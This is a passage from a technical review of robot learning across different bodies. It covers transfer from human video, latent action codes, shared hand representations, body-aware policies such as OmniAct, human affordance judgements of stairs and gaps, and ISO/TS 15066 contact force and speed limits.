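| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of attempts that succeeded completely, the third gives the share of items in the right place, and the last gives sorting accuracy. Each result comes from 20 to 40 attempts. The gain with the spices is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the gain with the dresser is only about two standard errors. In the table task, the gain is about one more correct item out of nine.

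Human video helped almost as much as a comparable amount of the robot's own data on the egg and dresser tasks, but the robot's own data was clearly better for clearing the table. On that task, human video was more like data from a different robot. Adding 400 demonstrations from another arm, a UR5, also improved the score, but by less than the robot's own data did.

In the two mobile tasks, the spices and the dresser, one part of the model chose the next step in words and a second part carried it out. Human video helped most when both parts trained on it. When only the first part trained on it, the second sometimes misinterpreted the command and picked up a spice bottle that was already on the tray. When only the second part trained on it, the first kept giving the command to pick up a bottle the robot was already holding.

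### Why varied robot data mattered

Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with six starting models. One had no robot training. Four had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task for the robots in the test. The last had also trained on many other kinds of robot. Human video gave no benefit with the first two models, a substantial benefit with the 75% and 100% models, and the most with the last. With the dresser, human video gave no gain until the model had trained on more than half of the combinations, and may have done some harm before that.

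The egg task shows the effect most clearly. With robot data alone, more varied pre-training soon stopped improving the score, since none of that data involved sorting by colour. With human video added, the score kept rising as the pre-training became more varied. More varied pre-training evidently made the model better at learning the sorting rule from human video.

A plausible reason is that a model trained on one robot can rely on that robot's appearance, while a model trained on many does better with features that work for all of them, some of which may also work for a hand. But more varied data sets are usually larger, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from variety rather than quantity.

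To see whether the model represented people and robots alike, Kareer and colleagues plotted its internal features with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map. Without robot pre-training, the human and robot data formed separate clusters. They overlapped more as the pre-training became more varied. This fits the explanation, but t-SNE distorts distances, and the researchers judged the overlap by eye. They also averaged over features that they describe as corresponding roughly to the task. The map therefore suggests that the model recognised the same kind of task in human and robot videos, but it is weaker evidence that the model matched individual movements.

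### Tasks recorded only on another robot

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team ran a similar test between robots in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). One model controlled the two-armed tabletop robot ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms, and the humanoid Apollo. The team tested each robot on tasks for which the data came only from another robot. For example, nearly all of ALOHA's own recordings showed tabletop work, so ten of its tests used tasks such as hanging tools on a vertical panel, which only the Franka arms had demonstrated.

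Models trained on a single robot did poorly on these tests. The full model did significantly better and sometimes completed the whole task. The team calls this zero-shot transfer, but the model had plenty of data from every robot and lacked only data from the tested robot on the tested task.

Part of the improvement came from a training recipe called Motion Transfer. ALOHA already had a large data set, and recordings from the other robots helped it little until the team also used the recipe. The Franka arms, with a moderate amount of data, benefited from both the added recordings and the recipe. The humanoid had the least data and gained most from the added recordings, but the recipe helped it less. The team suggests that the recipe may align bodies less well when they differ greatly. Because the team has not explained how the recipe works, outsiders can't tell whether it finds corresponding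 movements or helps in some other way.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a more open design, XL-VLA, for four robot hands with four or five fingers. Each hand has an encoder E, which turns its joint positions q into a short code z, and a decoder D, which turns a code back into joint positions. To transfer a pose from hand s to hand t, one computes

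z = E_s(q_s), then q_t = D_t(z).

The encoders and decoders learn from random poses, without demonstrations. Let δ be the vector from the tip of the thumb to the tip of another finger. Training penalises each decoder for failing to restore its own hand's pose, and penalises every pair of hands by

(|δ_s| − |δ_t|)² and 1 − cos(angle between δ_s and δ_t),

with more weight on tight pinches. The same code should therefore produce a pinch of the same width and direction on every hand. Without these terms, each hand restored its own poses more accurately, but the average error in pinch direction between hands rose from 12° to 63°. Sharing a code between hands is of little use unless something forces it to mean the same for each.

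For each hand, the researchers collected 50 demonstrations of each of ten tasks, and they trained one policy to predict codes. It succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 32% for a version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, that predicted joint positions directly. (The paper's text gives 90% and 55%, but its table shows these figures are for one task, pushing cans together.) The success rate rose by at least 36 percentage points on all four hands.

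XL-VLA also handled combinations of hand and task that were missing from its training data. On all of them, it did at least as well as a policy trained on one hand, whose movements were converted to the other hands by matching fingertips. But that policy had learned from only one hand's data, so the shared code may not be the only reason XL-VLA did well. The correspondence was also only partly learned, because the researchers specified which fingers matched across hands.

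### Codes for what changed between two frames

XL-VLA needs to know a hand's joint positions, and most video doesn't record any. A *latent action* is a learned code for what changed between two video frames. To learn such codes, engineers train two networks together. One sees both frames and produces a code z. The other sees only the earlier frame and z, and has to predict the later frame:

z = I(oₜ, oₜ₊ₕ), ôₜ₊ₕ = F(oₜ, z), with the loss |oₜ₊ₕ − ôₜ₊ₕ|².

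The code is too small to hold the whole later frame, so it has to summarise the change. A policy can then learn to predict codes from camera views and instructions, and a small decoder for each robot turns the codes into commands.

This method's weakness is that the loss treats all pixel changes alike, whatever caused them. If a person turns their head while reaching for a cup, nearly every pixel in a head camera's view changes, but the hand accounts for only a few of them. A small code may therefore describe the turn of the head better than the reach. The code can also depend on the actor's appearance, because a black gripper and a bare hand change the picture differently even when both move 5 cm to the left, and the loss doesn't reward using the same code for both. With only one camera, a hand moving towards the lens can look much like a hand opening.

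Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision*, tried to correct this with recordings of the robots' real movements. For every pair of clips i and j, they measured the similarity Sᵃ of the movements and the similarity Sᶻ of the codes, and added a penalty

λ Σ (Sᶻᵢⱼ − Sᵃᵢⱼ)².

Similar movements should then get similar codes, but the codes don't have to contain any robot's commands. In simulation, an ALOHA robot and a pair of Franka arms each demonstrated three tasks. Each then attempted its own tasks and the other's, 50 times per task.

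| What the policy learned to predict | Success on own tasks | Success on the other robot's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positions | 53.7% | 24.0% |
| Gripper motions | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Latent actions learned from video alone | 62.7% | 36.0% |
| Latent actions also trained to predict robot commands | 65.7% | 34.0% |
| Latent actions matched to similarity of joint motions | 66.0% | 46.0% |
| Latent actions matched to similarity of gripper motions | 70.3% | 53.0% |
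| The same, also comparing clips from different robots | 69.3% | 61.3% |
| The same, with wrist cameras added | 71.3% | 46.0% |

Training the codes to predict commands helped each robot with its own tasks but not with the other's, which is what one would expect if this training tied the codes more closely to particular bodies. Comparing gripper motions across robots worked much better. Each row of the table comes from one training run, so small differences may not mean much. When the researchers used the similarity penalty on only half of the recordings, success on the other robot's tasks was 68.3%, higher than when they used it on all of them. The tasks also overlapped, since the Franka arms had learned to press an alarm clock before they had to press a bell.

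The best codes did not enable the policy to control a new robot. Alvarez and colleagues trained a decoder for a pair of UR5 arms and left everything else unchanged. Some recorded UR5 movements still worked after conversion to codes and back. But when the policy chose the codes from views of the UR5, it failed in all 300 attempts. This was probably because the policy didn't recognise the situation with an unfamiliar arm in view, although the experiment doesn't prove it.

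Adding wrist cameras hurt transfer here, but Liu and colleagues found them useful in WLA³. Its latent actions combine several camera views with the robot's own joint readings, which helps distinguish movements that look alike from one camera. With the main camera alone, a readout identified the action in a clip 60.5% of the time. Wrist views raised this to 64.8% and joint readings to 67.9%. Almost all of the improvement depended on randomly hiding some inputs during training, which keeps the latent actions from relying on any one input. The readouts were trained and tested on the same kind of body, so these scores don't contradict the finding that wrist views can harm transfer between bodies.

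Lv, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models*, split the code in two. One half must reconstruct a stick-figure drawing of the robot's joints, which contains no colours, objects or background. The other half records whatever else changed, such as an object falling over. Robot commands then need to match only the first half. In predicted videos of robots, this reduced the average error in the gripper's position by 19.5% compared with an earlier model. The evidence that the method also transfers human motion to robots consists of example videos.

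### Testing a readout on a body it has not seen

Success on a robot depends on many things besides the codes, so researchers also test directly whether a network's features mean the same for different bodies. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model called WATCH. During training, WATCH is given a video of one person, that person's hand movements, and the first frame of a second person's video. It then has to predict the second person's movements and video. The two people do the same task in similar ways, but often in different places and with different cameras. Copying the appearance of the first video therefore doesn't help, which encourages the model to extract the motion.

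The researchers then fitted a readout on data from two bodies to predict nine measures of upcoming motion from the model's features, and tested it on a third body. The robot data came from three robots that WATCH had never trained on. For the human data, a different body presumably means other people recorded with other equipment. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the readout puts the clips in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

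| Model | Human data | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Original video model | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the same human data without pairing | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| WATCH | 0.18 | 0.28 |

This is transfer, because the readout had no data from the third body. If the features had represented each body's motion in an unrelated way, a rule fitted on two bodies would not have worked on the third. But the transfer is weak. For roughly bell-shaped data, a rank correlation of 0.28 means the readout would correctly identify which of two clips has the larger value about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.18 corresponds to about 56%.

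The original video model is also a weak baseline, since it had never trained on actions. On each kind of data, WATCH gained only 0.03 over the model trained without pairing. Most of the transferable information therefore came from learning to predict people's movements, and little came from pairing the videos.

It is hard to know how high these correlations could go without a score for a readout fitted and tested on the same body. Liu and colleagues' model allows that comparison, though on a different measure. With twelve kinds of action that both people and robots performed, a readout was right 48% of the time when fitted and tested on the same kind of body, and 21% when fitted on one kind and tested on the other. Guessing would give about 8%, so roughly a third of the advantage over guessing remained when the body changed.

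### Shared motion or a shared goal

Even strong alignment between human and robot hands could reflect how the hand moves rather than the result it produces. Motion and result nearly always go together in training data, since anyone who puts a cup on a shelf also moves a hand to the shelf. The reversed pliers separated motion from result for monkeys, and robot researchers need similar cases.

The shared code in XL-VLA clearly describes motion. Engineers can alter it directly, which they can't do with a shared pattern in a brain scan, and all four hands then change the shape of their grip. But the code for a grip is the same whether or not there is an egg between the fingers. The motion codes in Ren, Zheng and colleagues' *Tokens of Motion* (2026) are similar. They record how far a person's hand moved and turned and how wide it opened, and about 100 demonstrations are enough to train a decoder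 for a humanoid. Such a code can't distinguish lifting a cup from failing to grasp it and lifting an empty hand.

An experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that WATCH also depends on motion. They trained one version on random pairs of videos that showed the same task but not necessarily similar movements. After further training on a simulated humanoid, it succeeded in 38.8% of attempts, no better than the 40.9% of a model that had skipped the human video. The version trained on pairs with matched movements succeeded in 68.3%. If a shared goal were enough, the random pairs should have helped. The test is imperfect, however, because each clip lasted only three seconds, so two random clips of people washing dishes may show one person scrubbing and the other reaching for a towel.

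The egg task is the best evidence for something closer to a shared goal. The robot could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, and it learned from people where each colour belonged. That rule applies whichever hand does the sorting, but the robot could also sort eggs by learning to move left when holding a white egg and right when holding a brown one, without representing the finished arrangement. One could test this by starting with a brown egg already in the carton for white ones. Moving it to the other carton would suggest that the robot had learned the arrangement, though leaving it there might only mean that the robot had never learned to take eggs out.

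Another approach is to make the network predict what should happen to the object. Lv and colleagues capture some of this information in the half of the code they keep separate from the robot's motion, but they leave that half out when the model runs because computing it requires future frames. *PointPilot* (2026) describes a policy that predicts how points on an object should move in three dimensions, and a geometric converter then turns these movements into commands for each arm. In simulation, the policy's success rate fell by 10.4 percentage points when it moved from ALOHA to the ARX arm and by 16.6 points on the Piper arm, with no data from either. X-VLA, a general model that predicts the robot's own actions, lost 11.4 points on ARX and 64.7 on Piper. Piper looks much less like ALOHA than ARX does, so these results fit the idea that predicting the object's motion makes a policy less sensitive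 to the robot's appearance, though the models differ in other ways too. An object's path is still more specific than a goal, since a cup can reach the same shelf by many routes.

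## Reach: climbing stairs and picking up objects at arm's length

Some arms are too short to put a cup on a shelf, whatever path they take. Reach depends on the body, so an agent that changes bodies needs a new estimate of its reach. Psychologists have measured how people make such estimates for their own legs and shoulders, and the results help to explain what information a robot policy would need.

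### Stairs measured in leg lengths

In 1984 the psychologist William Warren asked short and tall people whether they could climb steps of various heights without using their hands. The limit for each group was the height its members judged climbable half the time. The tall group's limit was higher in centimetres, but *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* (Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso, 2018) puts both groups' limits at about 0.88 of leg length. Warren calculated leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height, according to *Climbability*, a page from the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center.

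A simple model of the body gives the same figure. When someone stands on one leg, the hip is at height L, the length of the leg. Suppose they lift the other thigh until it points straight up and let the lower leg fold down. If the thigh has length L₁ and the lower leg and foot have length L₂, the raised foot is at height

R = L + L₁ − L₂.

With L₁ at about 0.44 L and L₂ at about 0.56 L, R comes to 0.88 L. That is 66 cm for someone with 75 cm legs and 79 cm for someone with 90 cm legs.

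Enlarging the whole body by a factor k multiplies L, L₁ and L₂ by k, so R also grows by a factor of k and the ratio R/L stays the same. Because R in centimetres changes with body size, a short climber who used the tall climber's limit of 79 cm would attempt steps up to 13 cm too high. Body units are therefore the right measure for climbing stairs, although they misled the desert ants on stilts.

Other judgements follow the same pattern. *Information Is Where You Find It* (Warren, 2021) describes an experiment in which large and small adults walked through gaps of different widths. Both groups began to turn their shoulders when the gap was narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. When they only looked and judged whether they could walk straight through, both groups put the limit at 1.16 shoulder widths. Bumblebees start to turn sideways when a gap is less than about two wingspans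 wide.

To use such a ratio, a person has to see the gap in units of their own body. Eye height makes this possible. Suppose someone's eyes are at height E and the gap has width G and is at distance d. The base of the gap lies below the horizon by an angle α, with tan α = E/d. Half the gap's width spans an angle β, with tan β = G/(2d). Dividing one by the other removes the distance:

G/E = 2 tan β / tan α.

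Shoulder width is roughly a quarter of eye height, so 1.16 shoulder widths is about 0.29 eye heights. Warren and Suzanne Whang tested this by secretly raising the floor in front of the gap, which makes α smaller and should make the gap look wider. People did accept narrower gaps, and their limit was still 0.29 of their eye height above the false floor.

The evidence for stairs is less consistent. In another experiment, tall and short men and boys judged steps from projected images, and their answers did not differ with height. Using the ratio also means assuming that bodies have similar proportions and abilities, and later researchers considered strength and flexibility as well as leg length.

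A person whose body changes may need a new ratio. A backpack, for example, makes someone wider without raising their eyes, which changes the ratio between their eye height and the narrowest gap they can pass through. In 1987 Leonard Mark had people stand on blocks and judge which surfaces they could sit on or climb, and their judgements soon adjusted to what they could do on the blocks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Affordances* cites this as evidence that people adapt quickly when their abilities change, and adds that even young children can judge what other people are able to do. "Affordance" is the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an environment allows a particular animal to do.

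Some bodily changes take longer to adjust to. Lobo and colleagues describe Karen Adolph's finding that infants who had learned which slopes they could manage while crawling had to learn this again when they began to walk. According to Warren, locusts also relearn after each moult which gaps their larger bodies can step across, and they do so by walking over gaps.

### Describing an arm to its policy

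One ratio can work for many people because human bodies are similar. It would also work for arms A and C from the ink-dot example, which have the same shape. The dot was at 75% of A's full reach and 112% of C's, so only A could reach it. The ratio would fail for arm B, which can't reach points close to its shoulder because its links are unequal. Real robot arms differ even more, in the number of joints and the directions those joints turn, so a policy that accounts for these differences needs a fuller description of the arm than a ratio.

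Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, provide that description as a graph. Each joint, fingertip and marked point, such as the centre of the grip, is a node. For each node, the network receives:

- its position and, for a moving joint, the axis along which it slides or about which it turns
- its current setting, measured from the middle of its range
- its type, such as a sliding or a turning joint
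- the number of links between it and every other node.

Earlier policies often received a description of the robot that was separate from the scene. Fan and colleagues instead give the policy each node's position in the three-dimensional coordinates of each camera, and link that position to the camera's image. This makes it easier for the network to relate an elbow to a cup or cupboard in its way. The method requires a model of the robot and the exact position of every camera.

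To handle different numbers of joints, the network has 12 slots for nodes and fills them from the end, so the gripper always occupies the last slots, whether the arm has six joints or eight. The network ignores the empty slots. The output uses the same slots and gives a change in position for each joint. The network also predicts how the gripper should move, and the robot uses both predictions. It plans 31 steps at a time and carries out eight before taking new pictures.

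### Building a million arms

Learning how behaviour should vary with the body requires many bodies. Fan and colleagues wrote a program that generates simulated arms at random, varying their joints, link lengths, weight, motors and appearance. Of these arms, 84.4% collided with themselves, and 97.5% of the rest could not get their grippers into position to grasp sample objects, so only about 1 in 250 passed both checks. Arms with eight joints passed about 40 times as often as arms with six, presumably because extra joints give an arm more ways to reach each position.

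A planner then tried household tasks with each arm, such as picking up, placing, opening and closing objects. It succeeded about 35% of the time, and the researchers kept only the successes. This left 1,029,605 recordings from 800,196 arms, so most arms contributed just one or two. The simulator's usual method grasps objects from above, in positions worked out for a Franka arm. Fan and colleagues rotated the grasps at random and accepted any that the arm could reach, so the data contain grasps from above, from the side and from in between.

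### Results on unfamiliar arms

The main test used 2,000 simulated episodes in which both the arm and the scene were new. The researchers also tested the policies on two real robots, a Franka arm and an OpenYAM arm, which had to pick up and place objects. The OpenYAM arm had a fine-tipped gripper that none of the policies had been trained on.

The table includes two versions of a policy modelled on UMI, the handheld gripper with a camera. Both were trained on the same simulated recordings as OmniAct, but without the graph.

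| Policy | New simulated arms | Real Franka | Real OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 63.0% | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| UMI, three cameras | 57.9% | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| UMI, wrist camera only | 21.1% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| π0.5, trained on the Franka | 17.8% | 13 of 20 | unusable |
| MolmoAct2, a VLA | 14.7% (Franka version) | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 (YAM version) |
| LAP | not tested | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

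The low simulated score for π0.5 mostly shows that a policy trained on one arm does badly on random ones. The three-camera version of UMI is a much fairer comparison. OmniAct beats it in simulation by 5.1 percentage points, a modest lead but too large to be chance with 2,000 episodes.

Fan and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on three of the six kinds of task. With a limit of 500 steps, Astra succeeded in 41.1% of episodes and OmniAct in 64.7%. With 1,000 steps, Astra reached 54.8%, because it kept trying new solutions after a failure. Judging by the margins of error, Astra attempted only about 70 episodes, so the remaining gap of ten points could be due to chance. But OmniAct was faster. After 200 steps, it had succeeded in 43.9% of episodes and Astra in 9.6%.

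The OpenYAM results are more striking because that arm is so unlike the training data. Its reach of 0.76 m is shorter than that of about 99% of the simulated arms, and its motors are unusually weak. OmniAct succeeded thirteen times and three-camera UMI never did, a difference that can't plausibly be luck. OmniAct's lead over MolmoAct2, which succeeded seven times, could be luck (p ≈ 0.11), but OmniAct still did at least as well as a model trained on that type of arm. LAP had no successes, perhaps partly because of the particular gripper and cameras, since Fan and colleagues cite a 30% success rate for LAP on another YAM arm.

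The researchers then retrained OmniAct with less data or fewer inputs.

| Version | Change in success on new simulated arms |
|---|---|
| Half of the arms | −6.5 points |
| One eighth of the arms | −26.8 points |
| No graph | −5.1 points |
| No graph and only the wrist camera | −41.9 points |

Removing seven eighths of the arms hurt performance far more than removing the graph. But it also removed most of the recordings, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the variety of arms from that of the number of recordings. The scores in the last two rows exactly match those of the two UMI versions. The rows probably describe the same models, in which case they add no independent evidence about the graph.

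Fan and colleagues suggest that training on many arms is enough for new arms that resemble them, while the graph matters most for unusual ones. That would explain why the graph added 5 points in simulation but raised successes on the OpenYAM from 0 to 13. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on one unusual arm, one task and 20 trials. A better test would compare the two policies on simulated arms that differ more and more from the training arms.

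### From above or from the side

Fan and colleagues also looked at how OmniAct picked up objects. The OpenYAM arm grasped a cube from above, but for a knife lying flat it turned its gripper parallel to the table and closed on the blade from the side. They also compared the OpenYAM with a Lite6, an arm with a shorter reach, on the same task. Both arms grasped a nearby object from above. When the object was at the edge of the Lite6's reach, the Lite6 approached from the side with its gripper about 20° from the table, while the OpenYAM still grasped from above.

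The geometry makes this a sensible choice. Take an arm whose shoulder is 25 cm above the table, with 40 cm from shoulder to wrist and 15 cm from wrist to fingertips. To grasp from above, the wrist must be 15 cm above the object, which limits the horizontal distance to

√(40² − 10²) ≈ 38.7 cm.

With the gripper tilted to 20° from the table, the wrist is only 5.1 cm up and stays 14.1 cm short of the object. The limit becomes

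√(40² − 19.9²) + 14.1 ≈ 48.8 cm.

This arm can pick up a cup 45 cm away, but only from the side. If it measured 55 cm from shoulder to wrist, it could reach cups from above at distances up to 54 cm without tilting.

Both arms can meet the same goal, getting the cup into the gripper, but the plan of lowering the gripper onto the cup from above fails on the shorter arm. A policy trained only on the longer arm might treat the approach from above as part of the task, much as an infant might treat using its forehead as part of lighting the lamp.

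OmniAct's behaviour is consistent with taking the arm's reach into account, but the evidence is a few examples. Fan and colleagues don't report how often each arm used each grasp, or how the choice changed as the object moved outwards. If the policy takes reach into account, it should switch to a side grasp at about the same fraction of reach on similarly shaped arms, just as people turned their shoulders at about the same ratio of gap width to shoulder width. Changing the link lengths in the graph without changing the camera images would be a more direct test, similar to Warren and Whang's false floor.

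### Should a policy know which body it has?

Cloak, which masks the gripper in its own camera view, makes a new body look as much like the old one as possible, while OmniAct describes each body in detail.

The best argument for hiding the body from a policy is that the policy can then learn from fewer bodies. As Wang and colleagues point out, a policy that receives a description of its body still has to learn what each action means from the bodies it trained on, and GET-Zero had too few to learn from. Piseno and colleagues needed further training data from only one kind of gripper, whereas OmniAct fell to 36.2% when it had only about 100,000 arms to train on. Cloak could also use real recordings, which nobody could collect on 800,000 different robots.

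The best argument for describing the body is that the right plan sometimes depends on the body. As with the two grippers and the jar, a policy that can't distinguish the long arm from the short one must plan the same grasp for both. A converter can adjust the joint angles afterwards, but it can't easily change a grasp from above into one from the side. Cloak's converter also discourages tilting.

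The existing experiments don't settle the dispute. Fan and colleagues did not test Cloak, and the three-camera version of UMI had the arm in view, so they compared describing a body with only showing it. Cloak doesn't hide the body completely either, because its external camera still shows the robot. Piseno and colleagues chose tasks that two fingertips can do, which gave a body-aware policy little chance to benefit from a different strategy.

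A description of a robot's body may need much less data when the decision is narrower. In *GraspGen-X*, Han, Chao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that only proposes where a gripper should grasp an object. They describe the gripper by the box of space its fingers sweep through as they close, using 12 numbers for the box's size and position when the gripper is fully open and when it is half closed. They first trained the model on 25 simulated grippers, then tested it in simulation on ten real gripper designs with new objects.

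| Method | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the Franka gripper, used unchanged | 0.126 |
| The same, with each grasp shifted to allow for finger length | 0.398 |
| Model that receives the 12 numbers | 0.506 |

The simple shift accounts for most of the improvement, which supports the view that a converter can handle much of the transfer between robots. Adding the description improves results further, but the model that used it had also trained on 175 million sample grasps, compared with 7 million for the Franka model.

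A robot can also start planning without considering its body, then take the body into account before the plan is final. In *UMI-on-Air*, Gupta, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for a drone with an arm, using a policy trained on recordings from a handheld gripper. They point out that such a policy still depends on a body, because the recordings reflect what a human arm can do. A drone may be unable to follow the same path because it has to stay stable in the air.

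Like many action heads, their policy refines random numbers step by step, in this case into a gripper path a. At each step, a model of the robot's controller tries to follow the draft. For a simple arm, the cost of the draft is

L(a) = Σ |f(qₜ) − aₜ|²,

where aₜ is the gripper pose the draft asks for at time t, qₜ is the set of joint positions the arm would actually reach, and f converts these into a gripper pose. The method then shifts the draft in the direction that lowers L, gently at first and more strongly as the draft takes shape. If part of the path is out of reach, no joint positions can reproduce it, so L stays above zero and the shift pulls the path back towards the robot.

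This improved the drone's success rate without retraining the policy. However, L measures only whether the robot can follow the path, so a path that stops 5 cm short of the cup would score very well. The policy has to keep the path directed at the task, and it can switch to a side grasp only if people recorded side grasps. In Fan and colleagues' simulated tests, this kind of guidance raised the success rate of wrist-camera UMI only from 21.1% to 21.4%. That result is weak evidence about drones, because Gupta and colleagues expect fixed arms with precise controllers to follow such paths well even without guidance.

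The three methods can share the same goal and differ mainly in when the robot's body affects the plan. In OmniAct, the body affects it from the start; in UMI-on-Air, while the path is being generated; and in Cloak, only after the policy has chosen a motion. The later this happens, the easier it is to reuse data from other robots, but the harder it is to change strategy.

None of these methods has been shown to let a policy detect when a task is impossible for its body. Fan and colleagues placed objects within each real arm's reach or at its boundary, but not beyond it. A person who sees that a step is too high looks for another way up. Similarly, a robot with a cup just out of reach should move its base or ask for help instead of stretching towards the cup until time runs out.

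## Gentleness: contact forces when the body is heavier or stronger

A robot that misjudges its own force can break a cup or hurt the person holding it, while one that overestimates its reach usually only fails to pick the cup up. Gentleness is therefore worth preserving when the body changes, but the word covers several things, not all of which transfer.

Gentleness can mean limiting what contact does to a person or object, such as the pressure on someone's hand. It can also mean limiting the agent's own effort, such as using at most a fifth of its strength, or having a habit of moving slowly. Someone lifting a sleeping baby does all three at once, so watching them wouldn't show which one protects the baby.

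A rule that keeps contact gentle in one body can fail in another. Suppose a robot that can push with at most 100 N learns to use no more than 20% of its strength near people, which is 20 N. Under the same rule, an industrial arm that can push with 1,000 N will push with up to 200 N, well above the 140 N that an international specification allows for sustained contact with the chest. A fixed limit on effort isn't reliable either. A shoulder motor limited to 30 N m can push with 50 N at a hand 0.6 m away, but with 150 N at a point on the arm only 0.2 m from the shoulder. Speed is also a poor guide, since a hydraulic press can crush a hand however slowly it closes, and a table-tennis ball can hit someone at several metres per second and do no harm.

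Only the limit on what contact does to the person or object touched is a protective limit. It depends on the skin, bone or eggshell being touched and should stay the same when the agent's body changes. The permitted effort and speed depend on both that limit and the agent's own build, so engineers need to recalculate them for each body.

### A speed limit worked out from a force limit

In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people. For each part of the human body, it gives a maximum force, a stiffness and an *effective mass*, the mass that resists a push at that point. A thigh weighs about 10 kg but counts as 75 kg, because a standing person can't pull it back from a blow.

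*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the chest values as 140 N, 25 N/mm and 40 kg. The 140 N limit applies to sustained contact. For contact shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much, or 280 N. ISO kept these limits in its 2025 standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026).

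Zanella and colleagues also derive the speed limit that follows. They treat a collision as two masses with a spring between them. A robot with effective mass m(robot) moves at speed v towards a resting body part with effective mass m(person), and the spring is the person's tissue, with stiffness k. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. By then, conservation of momentum implies that the moving masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where

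1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot).

That energy is now in the spring, which stores F²/(2k) when it pushes with force F. Setting the two equal gives

v = F / √(μk).

ISO's version assumes that the collision dissipates all the lost energy, but Zanella and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't affect the peak force, which occurs at maximum compression, before any rebound.

For the chest, a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg has μ = 4.4 kg and a speed limit of 0.84 m/s, while one with an effective mass of 50 kg has μ = 22.2 kg and a limit of 0.38 m/s. If the heavier robot copies the lighter one's speed, it hits the chest with about 626 N, more than twice the force limit. The lighter robot hits with only 125 N at the heavier one's speed, so it is safe but needlessly slow.

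The effect of the robot's mass depends on what the robot hits. The table also uses ISO's values for the hand, and treats a trapped hand as having infinite mass because it can't move away.

| Contact | Force limit | Speed limit, 5 kg robot | Speed limit, 50 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back | 280 N | 0.84 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Hand, free to move back | 280 N | 1.40 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
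| Hand, trapped against a table | 140 N | 0.23 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

A free hand is so light that either robot knocks it aside. When the hand is trapped, the heavier robot has to move at about a third of the lighter one's speed. ISO's specification doesn't change the masses for trapped body parts, but Zanella and colleagues recommend changing them.

A robot's effective mass can also change in the middle of a task. ISO's simple rule estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts, plus the full mass of the load. When a robot with 20 kg of moving parts swaps a 2 kg load for a 10 kg one, its effective mass rises from 12 kg to 20 kg, and its speed limit for contact with a person's chest falls from 0.58 to 0.48 m/s. The true value also depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues warn that the rule is often too cautious but underestimates the mass in some postures,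 which could allow a dangerous speed. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe a controller that makes an arm respond to contact as if it were lighter, so it can move faster within the same force limit.

The formula covers heavier robots but not stronger ones, because it leaves out motor force. This may matter little in a short collision. But if the robot pins someone against a wall, its motors can keep pushing after all movement has stopped, so the robot also needs a direct limit on force.

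These limits are uncertain. Zanella and colleagues trace them to a study of when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain under slow pressure, along with earlier recommendations. The German Social Accident Insurance, DGUV, describes them as preliminary limits based on a literature survey, and has sponsored impact and pinching tests on more than 100 people to replace them. The formula can also be too strict. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compares it with measurements on a KUKA iiwa arm. At one position, the formula allowed 0.16 m/s for sustained contact, while the measured safe speeds ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 m/s, depending on how the robot stopped and whether it had a soft covering. Better data would change the permitted speeds, but the force limit for a given body part, such as the chest, would still be the same for every robot.

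### Gripping hard enough but not too hard

Holding an object requires a minimum force as well as a maximum. Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of an object of mass m. If the coefficient of friction is f, each finger can support at most f times the force N with which it presses. To hold the object still, each finger needs

N ≥ mg / (2f).

For a 0.3 kg object, each finger needs 2.9 N at a friction coefficient of 0.5 and 1.5 N at 1.0. If the robot accelerates the object upward at a, g becomes g + a. At a friction coefficient of 0.5 and an acceleration of 5 m/s², each finger needs 4.4 N, so a robot that moves more abruptly has to grip harder.

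Friction depends on both surfaces, so new fingertips change the minimum grip force even when the object stays the same. The maximum depends on how much force the object can bear. For example, a full paper cup of 0.3 kg might buckle if either finger presses with more than 4 N. A robot with rubber fingertips and a friction coefficient of 1.0 can safely hold it with 1.5 to 4 N per finger. A robot with metal fingertips and a coefficient of 0.3 needs at least 4.9 N, so it can't safely hold the cup by its sides. It would drop the cup if it copied the first robot's grip force, and crush the cup if it squeezed hard enough to stop the slipping. It has to support the cup from below or get fingertips with more friction.

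People handle this trade-off well. Johansson and Westling (1984) asked people to lift a small object between finger and thumb, and varied its weight and surface (sandpaper, suede or silk). Grip force rose in step with the lifting force and was higher on more slippery surfaces, so it stayed a little above the force at which the object would slip. When the surface changed without warning, people's first grip still suited the previous surface, but they corrected it soon after touching the new one. Numbing the fingertips impaired this correction. People evidently start from a remembered force and use touch to adjust it.

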